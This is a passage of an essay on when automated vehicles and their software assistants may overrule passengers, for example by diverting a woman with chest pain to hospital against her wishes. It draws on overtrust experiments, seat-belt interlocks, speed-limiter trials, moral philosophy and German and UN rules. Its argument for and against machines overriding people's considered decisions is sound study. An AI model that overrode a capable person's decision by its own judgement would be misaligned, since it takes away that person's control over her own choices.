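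In 2024 two men blocked the Waymo of another San Francisco rider, Amina, and demanded her phone number. According to KQED, the car stayed where it was after they left and started driving again only after she pressed the support button. Waymo said in a statement recorded in the AI Incident Database that she was safe throughout. That may be true, but nobody could have known it while the men were there. A human driver would probably have left as soon as the road was clear.

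Fulop and the other passengers were better at recognising the threat, but the car was probably better at measuring the gap between its bumper and the attacker. A frightened person who could order the car forward might run the attacker over. Garber and colleagues' reasoning implies that the two kinds of knowledge should be combined, which Fulop tried to do by calling support. The company then had both, but its rule did not allow the assistant to use what he said. The rule could have allowed the car to reverse or pull away slowly as soon as its sensors showed a clear path, without letting it push through anyone.

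Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Gazetteer SF that robotaxi companies have no solution for riders in immediate danger. He was commenting on an incident in which a man pulled a knife outside a Waymo. He said human drivers "are the captain of the ship" as well as drivers. The few reported incidents show that a car can be very good at avoiding collisions and still be unable to recognise what kind of emergency it is in. They don't show that robotaxi passengers are attacked more often than other people, or that passengers usually judge such situations well.

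### Following a faulty robot

People can also trust a machine's judgement too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher controlled, through a building to a conference room. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room first and drove round in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

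All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. Further trials brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them college students, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). An experimenter had told some of them that the robot was broken, and they followed it too. People doubted the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then a few followed its directions to a dark room blocked by furniture.

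The volunteers may not have believed they were in danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including politeness and the belief that following the robot was necessary to complete the study. The volunteers were also on foot and free to ignore the robot, so the experiment tested how people respond to advice, not to being overruled. In earlier simulated studies without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The difference suggests that smoke and time pressure changed how people behaved, but it does not show how a passenger would respond to a car.

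If passengers behave similarly, the company can learn less from their agreement than it seems. Suppose again that there is a 70% chance that the hospital would help, and that the car recommends going there. Suppose also, with figures that are again invented, that 95% of the passengers the hospital would help agree to go, as do 60% of those it would not help. A passenger's agreement then raises the probability that the hospital would help from 70% to only about 79%, but a refusal lowers it to about 23%. When people tend to go along with a machine, the few who object are more likely to have a good reason.

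The assistant should therefore ask the woman how she feels and what she wants before telling her what the software recommends. It also can't assume that everyone who doesn't press "cancel" agrees with the car. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that an Air Force official similarly told pilots not to use Auto-GCAS as a "crutch". A pilot who relied on the system to pull up for him would no longer be checking it.

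### When the machine should act first

A machine has the best claim to act before asking when there is little time, its task is narrow, its sensors are reliable and the person can cancel what it does. The cases differ on all four:

| Case | Time to ask | Task | Sensing | Way to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS | About 1.5 seconds | Miss the ground | Map and navigation, tested in flight | Paddle switch or firm push |
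| 737 MAX | Often seconds | Keep the nose from rising too far | One sensor, which failed | Switches that were hard to use in time |
| Autoland | Minutes | Land at a suitable airport | Wrong about the pilots | Pilots could take over |
| Robotaxi under attack | About six minutes | Escape without hitting anyone | Good at distance, poor at recognising threats | None for the passengers |
| Woman with chest pain | Perhaps ten minutes | Decide whether the hospital is worth it to her | Cannot detect a heart attack | None if the car ignores her |

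Delay can matter even when the person's judgement is perfect. The off-switch game has no penalty for waiting, but if waiting lowered the payoff by 3 in the worked example, deferring would be worth 10*r* − 6. Even deferring to a passenger who was always right would then be no better than diverting at once. For the pilot heading towards a mountain, the loss from waiting is far greater. For the woman, a minute of questions does little harm until the car reaches the turning for the hospital.

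A narrow task makes it easier for a machine to judge well, because the machine needs to know little about the person. Nearly every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground, but passengers with chest pain want different things. Engineers can also test a narrow system in advance, as the Auto-GCAS team did by flying aircraft toward hills, but they have no comparable way to test whether a stranger would rather risk dying than spend the night in hospital.

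These conditions can't always make up for one another. MCAS had a narrow task and little time, but its one faulty sensor was enough to make it deadly. A good way to cancel the machine's action can make up for some bad sensor readings, but only if the person is awake, knows about it and has time to use it.

An overheating battery in a robotaxi could meet all four conditions. Temperature sensors can detect it fairly reliably, a fire can spread quickly, and the car only has to stop somewhere safe and unlock its doors. The car should stop even if the passenger tells it to keep going. She can walk away, and if it was a false alarm, the assistant can send another car.

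Better sensors would not put the woman with chest pain in the same position, because the car could tell her what they detected. Suppose she wears a heart monitor that shares its readings with the car, and it detects signs of a heart attack. The company's estimate would be much better founded than any guess from a cabin camera, but the assistant could read her the result in ten seconds. If she still said "take me home", she would be refusing with the best information available in the car.

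## How people react to being overruled by a machine

If the woman hears her heart monitor's reading, says "take me home" and the car takes her to the hospital anyway, she may thank the company that evening or never get into a robotaxi again. No published experiment seems to have overruled passengers in a self-driving car after they refused something. The evidence comes from drivers whose cars took over or restricted what they could do, and from surveys about imagined cases.

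### A rescue and a missed turn

Maurer and colleagues, the engineers who think a car can be obliged to intervene, also tested how drivers would react. They recruited 24 people from a German university and the car-parts company Bosch, where some of the researchers worked. Half were women, 20 were under 40, and all but one reported a high or very high affinity for technology. The experimenter told them beforehand that the system could intervene in dangerous situations.

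Each person drove two routes in a simulator. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as they pulled out, and their car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other, they were following signs to a town when the experimenters asked them to take a photo and text a friend, to distract them from the last sign. All 24 participants missed the turning lane, and at the last possible moment the car braked hard and made the turn. On each route, half of the participants heard only beeps during the override and half heard a spoken explanation.

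After the rescue, 23 of the 24 drivers said they would want such a function in their own car. The one who didn't had heard beeps instead of a spoken explanation. He thought he had had the situation under control, and the beeping made him feel he had done something wrong. Another driver, just as sure of himself, heard a voice say that the car had overridden him to prevent an accident. He replied, "don't talk nonsense! You're lying!" Everyone who heard the spoken explanation said they wanted the function, so he must have too.

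Reactions to the missed turn were more mixed. One participant liked the help because he often lost his way, while another disliked the feeling of being in an emergency. Most people had kept their foot on the accelerator during the rescue, but when the car made the turn, they steered against it, braked or accelerated. Afterwards, those who had heard only beeps looked confused or frightened, while those who had heard an explanation were smiling or laughing. The explanation made no significant difference to how demanding people found the drive, but eight of the 12 people who heard beeps on this route disliked them, whereas only two of the 12 who heard the voice disliked it.

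These drivers resisted a turn that took them where they were trying to go. A hospital detour takes the woman away from her destination, so she might resist more. But the drivers may only have been startled, since the car swerved while they were texting, and people are likely to grip a wheel that moves by itself. A robotaxi could tell its passenger about a detour well before it turns. Of the 24 participants, 23 wanted a warning before the car took over.

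### What 24 drivers can show

In a more abstract questionnaire about trust, only eight participants preferred to hand over control in critical situations. Ten were undecided or said it would depend, and six wanted to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues take this as a sign that people's views are unsteady. But the answers could be consistent, because someone may want her car to brake for a police car she hasn't seen without wanting it to take over in every emergency. Either way, a company could get a much more favourable figure by asking people just after a successful rescue.

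Fourteen participants said they would stop using such technology if it behaved erratically, two said they would keep using it, and eight gave no clear answer. None of them had seen the car make an error, because it was right both times. A rule that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would look like a mistake to passengers who turned out to have nothing serious.

Even in a random sample, 23 out of 24 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 79% to nearly 100%, and this sample was far from random. The study is reasonable early evidence that drivers who like technology welcome being rescued from a mistake. It doesn't show how many passengers would accept being overruled after a refusal, because nobody in the simulator had been told about the danger and chosen to accept it, and everyone regained control of the car within moments.

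A closer test would put volunteers in a self-driving car, pay them for reaching a destination on time, and offer them a detour for their safety. Researchers would randomly choose some of those who refused and have the car take the detour anyway. But research ethics would require the volunteers to agree beforehand that they might be overruled, which the woman never did.

### The car that would not start

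The seat-belt interlock on American cars of the 1974 model year was much less popular than the simulated rescue, even though it only blocked an order to start the car, the mildest kind of override, and buckling up takes a few seconds. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, introduced the interlock without extensive trials.

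In one study funded by NHTSA, people driving rental cars wore seat belts on 56% of trips in cars with an interlock, about half of trips in cars with only a buzzer and a light, and 23% of trips in cars with neither. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

The interlock worked well at first. A survey in 19 cities found people wearing belts in about 67% of 1974 cars, compared with 28% of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. Then many owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it. A later survey reported by Automotive Fleet put belt use in 1974 models at 29%, so most of the gain had disappeared, though use was still higher than the 21% in 1976 models, which came out after Congress had ended the requirement.

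One reason for the hostility was that few people wore belts at the time, so the interlock interfered with what most drivers did every day. Marist Poll cites a figure of 11% to 14% of Americans, and notes that the interlock made many drivers feel controlled. A hospital detour might provoke less opposition because it would affect few passengers. But it would impose far more on each of them, and a single case, such as a sick woman driven past her own street, could become national news.

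Congress barred NHTSA from requiring the interlock or a buzzer that kept sounding. That left a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. Among rental-car drivers observed leaving Phoenix airport, 13.1% of those with this reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. Congress did not lift the eight-second limit until 2012 (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2025, NHTSA required a warning that keeps sounding while the car is moving and someone in front is unbelted, which it expected to save 22 lives a year. NHTSA (2026) has since delayed the compliance dates. The backlash against the interlock kept regulators from requiring a persistent chime for decades, even though a chime, while annoying, leaves the decision to the person in the seat.

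A supporter of hospital detours could reply that people got used to compulsion. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection, such as air bags, by two to one over any policy that forced them to wear belts. By 1992, 93% of the population lived in states that required belts, and by 2002 three-quarters of people wore them. This is a fair point, since it suggests that first reactions can change. But elected legislatures passed those laws, police enforced them with fines, and the car still started for people who weren't wearing a belt.

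The rental-car study also suggests that a trial could make detours look more effective than they are. It found that buzzers roughly doubled belt use, whereas an earlier study of privately owned cars had found no significant effect. The Transportation Research Board attributes the difference partly to people being less likely to tamper with a rental car than with their own. Robotaxi passengers have nothing to disconnect, so nearly everyone the company diverted in a trial would reach the hospital, but the results would leave out anyone who had stopped riding or stopped mentioning symptoms.

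### Speed limiters that drivers could cancel

Drivers are more tolerant of a machine that restricts their driving if they can switch it off. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes British trials of cars with a limiter that normally stopped them from accelerating past the speed limit. Drivers could cancel the limiter by pressing a button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The analysis covers 79 people, who each drove one of these cars for about six months, with the limiter active for the middle four.

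Speeding fell on most kinds of road while the speed limiter was active. Once the researchers switched it off, speeding was no lower overall than before the trial, so the limiter hadn't changed people's habits.

Drivers cancelled the speed limiter most on 70 mph roads. Young drivers cancelled it more than older ones, men more than women, and people who had said they intended to speed more than those who had not. Lai and colleagues conclude that "those who need it most" tended to use it least. *Would those who need ISA use it?* reports a similar pattern when drivers could choose whether to switch a limiter on. They used it for about half their driving time, and those who admitted to enjoying speeding used it less. The British trials may understate the problem, because the researchers turned away people with drink-driving convictions or more than two accidents in the previous three years.

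This is a serious weakness for road safety, since a speeding driver endangers other people. It is less clearly a weakness in a robotaxi with a "continue home" button. The passengers most opposed to going to hospital would press the button. A hard paternalist would regret that, but anyone who thinks a passenger capable of deciding should have the final say would want it.

The limiter reduced speeding even though drivers could override it with one press of a button. A detour that passengers could cancel might similarly help those with no strong objection, including some who feel too embarrassed to ask for a hospital. This supports suggesting the hospital to an undecided passenger and making it easy to say no. It doesn't apply to the woman who has already said "take me home", because she has in effect cancelled the detour.

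Drivers felt no less in control of their speed with the limiter than before. Lai and colleagues think this may be because the drivers could override it. Their satisfaction dipped after the first month and then rose. At the end, 54% were willing to have a limiter in their own car if using it was voluntary, and 56% approved of making every driver use one.

Support for making the limiter compulsory was as high as willingness to have a voluntary one, perhaps because participants felt less safe with the limiter when overtaking or in fast traffic, and that problem would shrink if every car had one. This reason for compulsion doesn't carry over to robotaxis, since the woman with chest pain gains nothing when the company diverts another passenger.

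### What people say about cars they have not ridden in

The best-known surveys about self-driving cars concern crashes. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people rated how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them and a relative to save more lives. The median rating was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that put its passengers first.

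People said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required such cars to minimise deaths. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying one was 21 with that rule and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that, by delaying the adoption of safer cars, the rule could cause more deaths than it prevented.

We can't tell from these answers, or from other findings about crash dilemmas, how many people would accept being taken to hospital after refusing to go. The surveys are useful mainly as a warning about which questions to ask. A pollster who asked only whether robotaxis should take people with chest pain to hospital would miss the people who say yes but would not ride in one that did.

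The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, polled about 113 readers on who should decide what the car does in Millar's tunnel problem, where it must kill either its passenger or a child. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports that 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers. Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) reports that 55% of the reasons given for choosing the passenger appealed to her freedom to make life-and-death decisions.

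This is only limited support for Millar's view, because he helped design and analyse the poll, the readers chose to take part, and 93 of them were men. More people would probably leave the decision to the passenger if no child's life were at stake, but the poll did not include that case.

Another of the initiative's polls is closer to a case of a machine refusing an order. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who tells her care robot to fetch her a drink against her doctor's advice. The poll drew 325 responses and included a similar case, in which a severely obese man orders junk food after a stroke. More than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else did. When the pollsters asked directly whether ownership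 should matter, respondents split evenly.

The poll does little to support overruling robotaxi passengers, even though they do not own the cars. A robot that won't fetch a drink has only declined an order. Driving the woman to hospital is more like taking away a drink Emma had poured for herself, which the poll did not ask about. One respondent suggested that the robot should object once or twice, with some show of care, and then obey. The assistant would do much the same if it tried to persuade the woman and then took her home.

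### Acceptance and justification

These figures don't show whether overruling someone is right. If 23 of 24 drivers want a function, a company has good reason to offer it, but their approval doesn't give the company the right to impose it on the other driver. People also reject measures that would do them good with little downside, as many did with the interlock, and go along with machines they should doubt, as volunteers did when they followed a faulty robot during a fire alarm.

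A rule also does little good if people avoid it, and how much harm this does depends on how they avoid it. In the earlier invented example, 200 detours save one life, and 180 of the passengers are not having a heart attack. If 14 in every 24 of those 180 gave up robotaxis, the company would lose 105 customers. If each of them then travelled 1,000 miles a year in ordinary cars for ten years, they would travel about a million miles in total. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so even if robotaxis never killed anyone, the switch would add about 0.01 expected deaths.

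Losing customers would matter much more to the company than to public safety. To cancel out one life saved, people would have to travel roughly 80 million miles in ordinary cars instead of self-driving ones. A few angry riders could not cause a shift that large, but a national scandal might. The bigger danger to life is that passengers will hide their symptoms to avoid a detour.

Lawmakers could overreact too. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring either the seat-belt interlock or a persistent buzzer. After a scandal about one passenger taken to hospital against her will, a legislature might restrict what assistants may do for passengers who have passed out, although almost everyone would want that help.

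A company might try to justify its detours by asking passengers a month later whether they were glad of them. The survey would miss those who had died or would no longer speak to the company. The answers would also depend partly on luck. Suppose two women refuse to go to hospital for the same reasons, after hearing the same warning, and the company diverts both. One turns out to have a blocked artery, accepts treatment and is grateful, while the other has indigestion and is furious. The company had the same information about both when it diverted them, so either both diversions were justified or neither was.

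## Other people at risk, and passengers who disagree with one another

So far the woman with chest pain has risked only her own life. If she wants the car to endanger other people to get her to the hospital, the company has a different reason to overrule her, and Mill's harm principle allows it to. It is harder to say how much danger to others is too much, and who decides when the people in the car disagree.

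### A person in the road

In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), the philosopher Fiona Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital down a very narrow road. A pedestrian is trapped ahead, and the car cannot swerve. If it stops, the delay will kill the passenger, and if it carries on, it will crush the pedestrian.

One person dies either way, so counting deaths does not settle whether the car should stop. Woollard thinks it must, because doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that any ethics of driverless cars that let it drive on would be "utterly implausible". In another of Woollard's examples, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. A boulder blocks the road, and he can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. Woollard thinks Bob may not push it, but that if the boulder were already rolling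 towards Victor, Bob may drive on without putting his car in its way, even though Victor would die.

Woollard explains the difference in terms of ownership. Victor's body would not really be his own if Bob could crush it to save himself, and Bob's body and car would not really be his if he had to give them up whenever somebody else needed them more. A car that drives over the pedestrian to save its passenger does what Bob would do by pushing the boulder onto Victor.

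Because nobody is driving a self-driving car, some philosophers think it is more like lightning, which can kill a person without violating her rights, than like a human driver. Woollard considers a case from Warren Quinn, in which a man on his way to rescue five people sees someone on the railway track and chooses not to pull the cord that would stop his train. Quinn says the man does harm through the train, because he controls it and intends it to go on. Woollard doubts that control and intention are the right conditions. Someone who could stop a log rolling towards his enemy, but wants it to hit the enemy, only allows harm. A driver who is too scared to swerve does harm without intending to.

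Woollard concludes that people may have to settle by convention whose act it is when a driverless car kills someone. But they should not decide that it is nobody's act and that the car is therefore free to drive on. The pedestrian needs the same protection under any convention. If the passenger shouts "Don't stop!", the car has to refuse. Refusing an order is usually the mildest kind of override, but here the passenger dies as a result.

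### An order to speed

A passenger is much more likely to ask the car to hurry than to ask it to hit someone. If the hospital is three miles away, the trip takes six minutes at an average of 30 mph and four minutes at 45 mph. Those two minutes can matter in a heart attack, but at 45 mph the car has 2.25 times as much energy in a collision and needs about 2.25 times the distance to brake.

Woollard's case does not settle this one, because speeding will probably hurt nobody, and a ban on putting others at any risk would rule out driving altogether. Suppose, with invented figures, that speeding saves one in 1,000 passengers who are having a heart attack, and kills a bystander on one trip in 100,000. If every passenger who gave the order were having a heart attack, speeding would save 100 people for each one it killed. But passengers who were late for a plane would soon learn to claim a heart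 attack, and if only one in 100 of those who gave the order were really having one, speeding would kill as many people as it saved.

Anyone who accepts Woollard's distinction should want the expected benefit to the passenger to exceed the expected harm to bystanders, because the car would be killing the bystanders, whereas an illness would be killing the passenger. Woollard does not say by how much. GenEth's hospital case, in which the ethicist left a speeding driver in control, does not help answer this because its scores included no danger to people outside the car.

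Cities let ambulances take some of these risks, but an ambulance has a siren to warn people, and a dispatcher has usually judged the trip urgent. A robotaxi should keep to the speed limit and take the fastest route while the assistant finds out whether an ambulance can meet it.

### Stopping a wrong act

Refusing to speed overrules the passenger, but on one Kantian account it need not violate her autonomy. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, start from the idea that people act for reasons, which have to be coherent. A man who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with that reason stole, shops would lock up their watches and he would not get away with it. Because his reasons are incoherent, they do not amount to a real plan of action, and a guard who stops him does not violate his autonomy. A passenger who fakes chest pain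 to make the car hurry fails the same test, because if everyone did it, the company would stop believing passengers who report chest pain.

A plan also has to respect other people's plans and, among the options that pass these tests, do the most good overall. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) adds that coercion must prevent only the wrong act. Someone may grab a mugger's arm, but may not tie a man up to stop him lying on his tax form, because that would also prevent many innocent acts. Hooker allows exceptions, such as tying up a burglar who would do the same to the householder if their roles were reversed. A car may therefore refuse to speed, but that does not give the company a reason to lock the passenger in.

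Kim, Hooker and Donaldson apply the test about other people's plans to a driver who is actually steering. A pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car. The driver can brake in time to miss him, but another car is following closely. The reasoning has two steps:

1. If the driver brakes, the car behind may hit her. But she can rationally believe that it might stop in time, so braking is compatible with the plans of the person in it, even if a crash is likely.
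2. If she does not brake, she will kill or badly injure the pedestrian. She cannot rationally believe that this is compatible with his plans.

She should therefore brake. In a self-driving car, the software's designer takes the driver's place in the argument. An earlier version, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), adds that surveying drivers' opinions about such cases is of little use, because the answer depends on the physics.

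The answer is sensible, but the method treats likely harm and certain harm very differently. Failing to brake would pass the test too if the pedestrian had a slim chance of jumping clear. An order to speed passes for the same reason, since the car will probably hit nobody. The case against speeding in a real emergency therefore has to rest on the total good and harm, which depends on how many other passengers tell the truth about having one.

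Another of Hooker and Kim's principles could help. It forbids acts that are bound to interfere with somebody's plans, even if nobody can say whose. Hooker's example is throwing a bomb into a crowd. A company that let its whole fleet speed on request could expect to kill someone eventually. But a large enough fleet that never speeds will probably kill someone too, so applying the principle this way would forbid robotaxis altogether.

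### When she risks only herself

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson mention self-defence and stopping people from harming others as examples of justified coercion. But their definition of an unethical plan is broader, covering any plan where another permissible option would do more good for everyone affected, including the person whose plan it is. If going to hospital would be better for the woman with chest pain than going home, her plan to go home could count as unethical, in which case taking her to hospital would not violate her autonomy. Conly and Arneson at least admit that a detour overrides something that belongs to her.

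This result doesn't always follow. The test is only whether she can rationally believe that going home does as much good as the alternatives. A passenger may well believe that if she had the same pain last month and came home with antacids, or if she has incurable cancer and has decided to stay out of hospitals. It is harder to believe for a passenger who says, "It's probably my heart, but I can't face a hospital," though Mill would let the passenger go home in all three cases.

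The simplest fix is to stop counting a person's own good as a reason to coerce her. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) suggests this approach when it argues, on Kantian grounds, that self-driving cars and similar machines should concentrate on duties of justice instead of personal virtue. Kant calls an action rightful if it "can coexist with the freedom of every other under a universal law". Going home with chest pain meets that standard even if it is unwise, while driving over the pedestrian does not.

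But the woman has a son at home, so arguably she isn't risking only herself. Mill allowed society to act when someone breaks a definite duty to another person. He thought a man who drinks so much that he can't support his family deserves blame for failing them, not for drinking. In 1963, an American judge ordered a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness partly because she had a baby to look after.

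Later courts have generally been reluctant to force treatment on parents for their children's sake, and they are right to be, because doing so would give a mother less authority over her own body than a childless woman with the same illness. Her son is still a good reason for the assistant to keep talking to her, since she may decide to go to hospital after all if a neighbour can sit with him.

### Four rules for one car

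Suppose the woman says "take me home", while her companion and another friend in the car ask for the hospital. Her sister booked the ride on her own account, is following it on her phone, and asks for the hospital too. The company could adopt any of these rules:

- The person whose body is at stake decides.
- The account holder decides.
- A majority of the people in the car decides.
- Anyone may stop the car, but nobody may order a danger for the others.

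If the choice belongs to the person whose body is at stake, the car takes the woman home, as it would if she were alone. Hospitals treat relatives similarly. A husband can argue with his wife about an operation, but he cannot consent to it for her if she is capable of deciding for herself. The companion may strongly want her to go to hospital, but as Hooker and Kim put it, a preference is not an action plan, and taking her home does not stop him from doing anything, provided the car lets him out when he asks.

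That distinction also works against her. Hooker and Kim discuss a patient who would prefer that a machine not tell a supervisor he has refused his medicine. They say telling the supervisor does not violate his autonomy unless it restricts something he plans to do. By that reasoning, the assistant could call 911 over the woman's objection, as long as she could still send the crew away.

The rule that the person at risk decides where the car goes fails when that person cannot decide, and when two people are at risk. Suppose one passenger needs urgent help and her diabetic companion needs the insulin at his flat on the other side of town. Each has a claim to the car, so the company has to send an ambulance or a second car, and first help whoever can wait least.

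If the account holder decides, the woman goes to hospital because her sister paid the fare. The sister is not in pain and has not heard the assistant's warning or the woman's reasons for refusing. Under this rule, a passenger with no smartphone would give up authority over her own life by letting someone else book her taxi. The rule would be worse still if a violent husband held the account. An account holder can reasonably choose the destination when everyone is well, but paying for the ride does not entitle her to make medical decisions for the passenger.

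A majority vote would also send the woman to hospital, by two to one. If only her companion were with her, the vote would be tied, and if she were alone, she would go home. Her authority over her own body would therefore depend on how many friends were in the car. *A Kantian Course Correction for Machine Ethics* argues that majority rule is legitimate only if it respects people's rights, and this vote does not respect hers.

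A majority of passengers can't overrule a capable patient, even if they are right about the medical question, just as three cardiologists who agree can't. One possible defense of voting is that groups judge better than individuals. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right, and judge independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time. But friends who have been arguing in the same car don't judge independently, so that figure doesn't apply to them.

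Under the last rule, the companion can make the car pull over but can't send it to the hospital. Since going home endangers only the woman, she gets home after a delay. Woollard's account supports the ban on ordering the car to endanger others. A car carries its passengers with it, so one that blocked a crash to protect strangers would put its passengers at risk without their doing anything. If the woman ordered the car to speed, she would put her companion at risk in a similar way, so he should be able to refuse.

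The right to stop the car causes more trouble. If the woman wants to go to the hospital and her companion thinks she is making a fuss, he could press the button, and the delay could kill her. He could also stop the car at every corner until she gave in. On a road like the one in Wuhan, stopping would endanger everyone on board. Unless the car itself is dangerous, he needs only the right to get out at a safe place, and the car should then continue.

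The first rule comes closest to working, as long as the company adds the right to get out and the ban on dangerous orders. No published study seems to have tested any of these rules, or examined how people in a self-driving car settle a disagreement about a medical emergency. Research on shared automated rides has mostly been about whether people would share a car with strangers. Suppose a stranger sharing the ride has a flight to catch when the woman asks to go to the hospital. The detour delays him but does not endanger him, so she should come first, and the company can send him another car.

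### When relatives speak for her

The companion's opinion matters more if the woman is too confused to decide. Doctors then look first for someone she has appointed to speak for her, and otherwise turn to close relatives, although the rules differ from place to place. The relatives are supposed to say what she would want, not what they want for her. If they disagree, the hospital usually treats anything urgent while it tries to settle the dispute, which sometimes ends up in court.

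When a passenger falls seriously ill, the car's assistant has little time and cannot check who anyone is. The man beside her may be her husband or someone she met an hour ago. The assistant should therefore treat what he says as evidence about her condition and wishes. "She had a heart attack last year" is useful from anyone. If her sister says over the phone that she has refused all further treatment, the assistant should ask whether the refusal is in writing and tell the ambulance crew, who can examine her and read any document. Unless someone can produce a clear refusal that covers the emergency, the company should get her urgent help.

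### Parents, children and accounts

A nine-year-old having an asthma attack can't decide for himself, so his parent normally decides for him. Suppose his mother wants to go home, where his spare inhaler is, and her friend wants to go to the hospital. Doctors often accept a parent's choice even when they would have preferred another, but they try to override a refusal that puts a child in serious danger. The Canadian court overrode such a refusal when it ruled against the parents of the boy with the blocked shunt. In a 1944 case about child labour, the US Supreme Court said that parents' freedom to become martyrs doesn't allow them to make martyrs of their children.

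If the boy is wheezing a little and talking normally, the car should follow his mother's instruction. If he can't finish a sentence or his lips are turning blue, the assistant should call 911 at once, and the car should follow the dispatcher's advice even if she objects. Overruling her in this case isn't paternalism towards her, because the life at stake is her son's.

Teenagers are a harder case, and they are more likely to ride alone on a parent's account. Suppose a 15-year-old girl has severe stomach pain and asks to go home, while her father asks the company to take her to hospital. His request should carry weight because he is her father. Booking the ride would not give her school the same authority. The assistant should still ask the girl why she wants to go home, since she may know something her father doesn't.

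English courts let children under 16 consent to treatment if they understand it well enough, but have overruled some teenagers who refused treatment that could save their lives. A robotaxi company could apply the same rules to hospital trips. If a girl asks to go to the hospital and her father orders the car to take her home, the car should take her to the hospital. She may be pregnant and afraid to tell him, or he may be the person who hurt her.

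## Who has the last word in law and in robotaxi services

A robotaxi company cannot choose freely between these rules, because the law limits what it may do to its passengers. Most of the law on overruling automated cars concerns drivers. A few newer laws cover passengers, and much older law on carriers and false imprisonment applies to anyone who transports people.

### Germany's balance of freedom and safety

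In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed experts to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 20 rules have no legal force of their own.

Under the fourth rule, lawmakers should balance personal freedom of choice against "the freedom of others and their safety". This is close to Mill's harm principle because it concerns the safety of other people, whom the woman who goes home with chest pain does not endanger. But the rule also mentions people's need for protection, so a paternalist can find some support in it.

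Rule 7 gives the protection of human life top priority, which seems to favor paternalism, but it applies when a car cannot avoid a hazard, and it ranks people above animals and property. It does not rank a person's life above her own decisions about it. When the commission discusses drivers who want to take back control, it defends their freedom to make objectively unreasonable choices and concludes, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." One of its examples is an aggressive driving style, which can endanger other road users. If the commission tolerates some of that, it would have little reason to object to a passenger who risks only herself.

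The commission accepts cars that warn a tired driver but is wary of cars that overrule her, such as one that will not start until she has taken a break. It compares such a car to a care robot that forces patients to take their medicine, and insists that people must be able to decide both matters for themselves. The comparison is weak, because a tired driver may kill somebody else, whereas a patient who skips her pills usually harms only herself. The woman with chest pain, like the patient, mainly risks her own life, so the commission's objection applies better to her than to the tired driver.

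Rule 19 requires a car to reach a "safe condition" by itself in an emergency. The commission also lets the car keep control when there is no time to hand over to a driver. It left others to agree on what a safe condition is, and the European Union has since defined the similar term "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car parked on the hard shoulder meets that definition even if its passenger is having a heart attack. A German law of 2021 helps a little by requiring a human supervisor to contact the people on board as soon as a driverless car enters such a state.

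### When the system may resist a driver

The United Nations sets technical rules for cars that many countries adopt. One of them, UN Regulation No. 157, covers lane-keeping systems with conditional automation (Level 3). The driver can override the system by braking harder than it does or by turning the wheel with enough force. The force threshold is meant to prevent accidental overrides, such as when a knee bumps the wheel.

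As an exception, the system may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Auto-GCAS similarly ignores some of a fighter pilot's inputs while it pulls the plane up. Both systems resist for a few seconds to prevent a crash that the person almost certainly does not want. Neither rule would let a machine resist a considered decision for the rest of a journey.

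Britain has proposed changing the word "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction to Regulation 157, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend GRVA/2026/13* (2026). A driver can override a system for a moment without deactivating it. A separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers assisted cars.

Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, recommend giving people less power to override as automation increases. Christoph Lütge had been a member of the German commission. Their advice, which is not law, has three steps:

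- Up to Level 3, the driver should be able to override the car at any time.
- At Level 4, she should be able to do so only when it does not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, perhaps after a delay.
- At Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere, it needs no override.

They would also limit the override for a driver who has been drinking, and have the car ask her to confirm. They would limit it at Level 4 mainly because a sudden intervention can disrupt what the car is doing and increase the risk for everybody. That is a good reason not to let a passenger grab the wheel, but it does not apply to a passenger who asks to go home, because the car plans a new route and drives as safely as before. The limit on drunk drivers does not apply to drunk passengers either, since they will not be driving.

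### A passenger's right to stop the car

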